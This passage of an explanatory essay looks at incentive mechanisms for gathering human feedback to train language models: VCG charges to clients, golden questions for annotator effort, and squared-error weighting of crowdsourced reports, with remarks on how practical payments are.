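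The developer in these experiments chooses the best model from a fixed list, so the VCG proof already guarantees that no group can do better by lying. The figures are more useful for showing how strong the incentive to lie would be if the model were free, in which case this group could have nearly quadrupled its value by tripling its claimed size.

Real training is harder because there is no list to search. To find each client's pivot term, the developer has to work out which model it would have trained without that client, so twenty clients require twenty extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer could search the intermediate versions saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra computation. But those versions depend on the client's own report, so honesty might no longer be exactly the best choice. The developer could instead shorten the extra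 training runs. This keeps honesty the best choice, but a short run may produce a model that is worse for the other clients than the final one, and the developer would then owe the client money.

The main run can also stop short of the best model, which leaves room for profitable lies, as with the grid operator's software.

### Annotators who only want to be paid

A client who will use the model can weigh the charge against the benefit, but many of the people paid to compare responses will never use the model they help train. They care about their pay and how long the work takes.

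Under VCG, annotators who don't care which model results still have no incentive to misreport their preferences, but their truthful reports are useless to the developer. They get the same utility from every model, so their honest answers in the Bradley–Terry sense are coin flips, and answering at random is also the fastest way to finish. The developer wants annotators to judge carefully which response a user would prefer, and has to pay them for that effort.

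*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company can motivate annotators whose effort it can't observe. In one version of the model, an annotator whose effort is 0.7 gives a considered answer 70% of the time and guesses otherwise. The company mixes in $n$ test questions, known as golden questions, whose answers it can check. It uses them to estimate the annotator's effort and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

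Adding golden questions makes the test more accurate, but annotators can respond by easing off until their effort is only just above the threshold, where the test still makes mistakes. As a result, the company's loss relative to a company that could control effort directly shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. At that rate, going from 25 golden questions to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.4. If annotators always made the same effort, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially as $n$ grew.

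This result assumes that annotators dislike risk, so an unreliable bonus is worth less to them than its average value. If they didn't mind risk, a single golden question would be enough.

A golden question needs a clear answer, because a question that splits careful annotators evenly can't distinguish them from annotators who guess. It also has to look like the other questions, or annotators will make an effort only when they recognise a test. Liu and colleagues use an existing scoring model to find pairs of responses where one is clearly better, and suggest having experts check the selection. Among the 10% of pairs the scoring model was most certain about, it agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined.

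An experiment with 90 online annotators then compared these questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed any, and the gap was larger for the realistic golden questions than for the attention checks. This is good evidence that realistic questions are better at identifying careful annotators, but weaker evidence that they make anyone more careful, because those who pass may have been more careful to begin with.

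Golden questions also give little protection against an annotator who wants to influence the model. Someone could answer the easy questions correctly, collect the bonus, and slant their answers on politics or religion, where there is no agreed answer to check. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that responses that reflect no genuine preference are common on questions of value, which matter most for alignment. Golden questions are also least available for those topics.

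### When the truth comes out later

Some feedback concerns facts that the developer can check afterwards. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, use the example of a navigation app that asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested and later receives data from road sensors. The app combines the drivers' reports into a weighted average, uses it to train a language model, and adjusts each driver's weight once the sensor data arrive. Drivers want as much weight as possible because it brings them influence or pay.

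A poorly chosen formula for the weights encourages workers to exaggerate. Suppose a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth (1 for congestion, 0 for none), ½ for a report within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 from an honest report, but 0.6 from a report of 80% or more.

Hao and Duan instead multiply a worker's weight after each round by

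$$1 - \alpha(\text{report} - \text{truth})^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. If a round has several questions, they use the average squared error. A worker who believes that congestion is 60% likely has an expected squared error of 0.24 when reporting 60% and 0.33 when reporting 90%. Honesty always gives the lowest expected error, and therefore the highest expected weight.

Honest reporting depends on the exact formula. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, instead multiplies the weight by the similar-looking $e^{-\eta(\text{report}-\text{truth})^2}$. This exponential curve flattens out as errors grow, so a large error reduces the weight by less than it should. With $\eta = 1$, the same worker does best by reporting about 68%.

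Over $T$ rounds with $N$ workers, the app's total squared error exceeds that of the single most accurate worker by at most $3\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. For 50 workers and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.04 per round. The excess still grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ if the app can ask just one worker per round. If the app uses the median of the reports instead, the excess can grow in proportion to $T$, because the median never gives more weight to workers who have been accurate. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds.

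If the sensors are wrong with probability $\epsilon$, a worker's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\epsilon$.

Hao and Duan describe workers who want influence, but the proof assumes that they maximise their own weight. A worker's influence depends on their share of the total weight, which also changes when others make mistakes. A worker who cares about that share can sometimes gain by distorting their report.

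The method also needs a true answer to check reports against, and no measurement can supply one for questions such as which of two condolence letters is kinder. For such cases, researchers have developed peer prediction methods, which reward annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's. Most of these methods, like the bonus for matching the neighbours' answers, make honesty only an equilibrium.

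### Who would pay, and in what units?

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments for feedback often impractical, and Hao and Duan point out that settling payments with mobile users after every query would be expensive. Charging people for answers is even harder. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could charge them through taxes, or that a large AI company could reduce what it pays labellers. A labeller could expect to lose money under their formula, so the company would have to add a fixed wage large enough to keep labellers from leaving.

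With many users, the charges become too small to collect. Suppose there were 1,000 legal departments and 1,000 marketing departments with the same values as before, and the developer scaled up the penalty so that the best model stayed the same. The charge to each honest legal department would drop from £28 to about 3p. But the amount each could gain by lying if there were no charges would also drop, from £61 to about 6p. A developer with very many users may therefore have little need to charge individuals, if it limits the weight anyone can claim. Organised groups and people with several accounts would still be a problem.

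The clients whom Sun and colleagues describe are few enough to charge, but they have to value the AI model in money, and the scores in the formal model don't measure that value. In one version, the developer rescales the scores so that every client's favourite response scores 1. A member of one client then counts as much as a member of another, even if the first would pay £1,000 for a better model and the second only £10. The formula also treats a score of 1 as worth one unit of money to each member. If it is really worth two, a client with three members does best by claiming six. The client is then using its reported size as a bid, and it can't choose that size well without knowing what the model is worth.

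Comparisons that include money could help, as they did for the households. The developer could offer a hospital a choice between two models at different prices and vary the price difference. But the hospital would be comparing whole models, and each model's effects are spread over thousands of conversations. A doctor can easily say which of two summaries of a patient's notes is better, but would find it much harder to say whether the hospital should pay another £500 a year for a model that writes the better kind of summary 5% more often.
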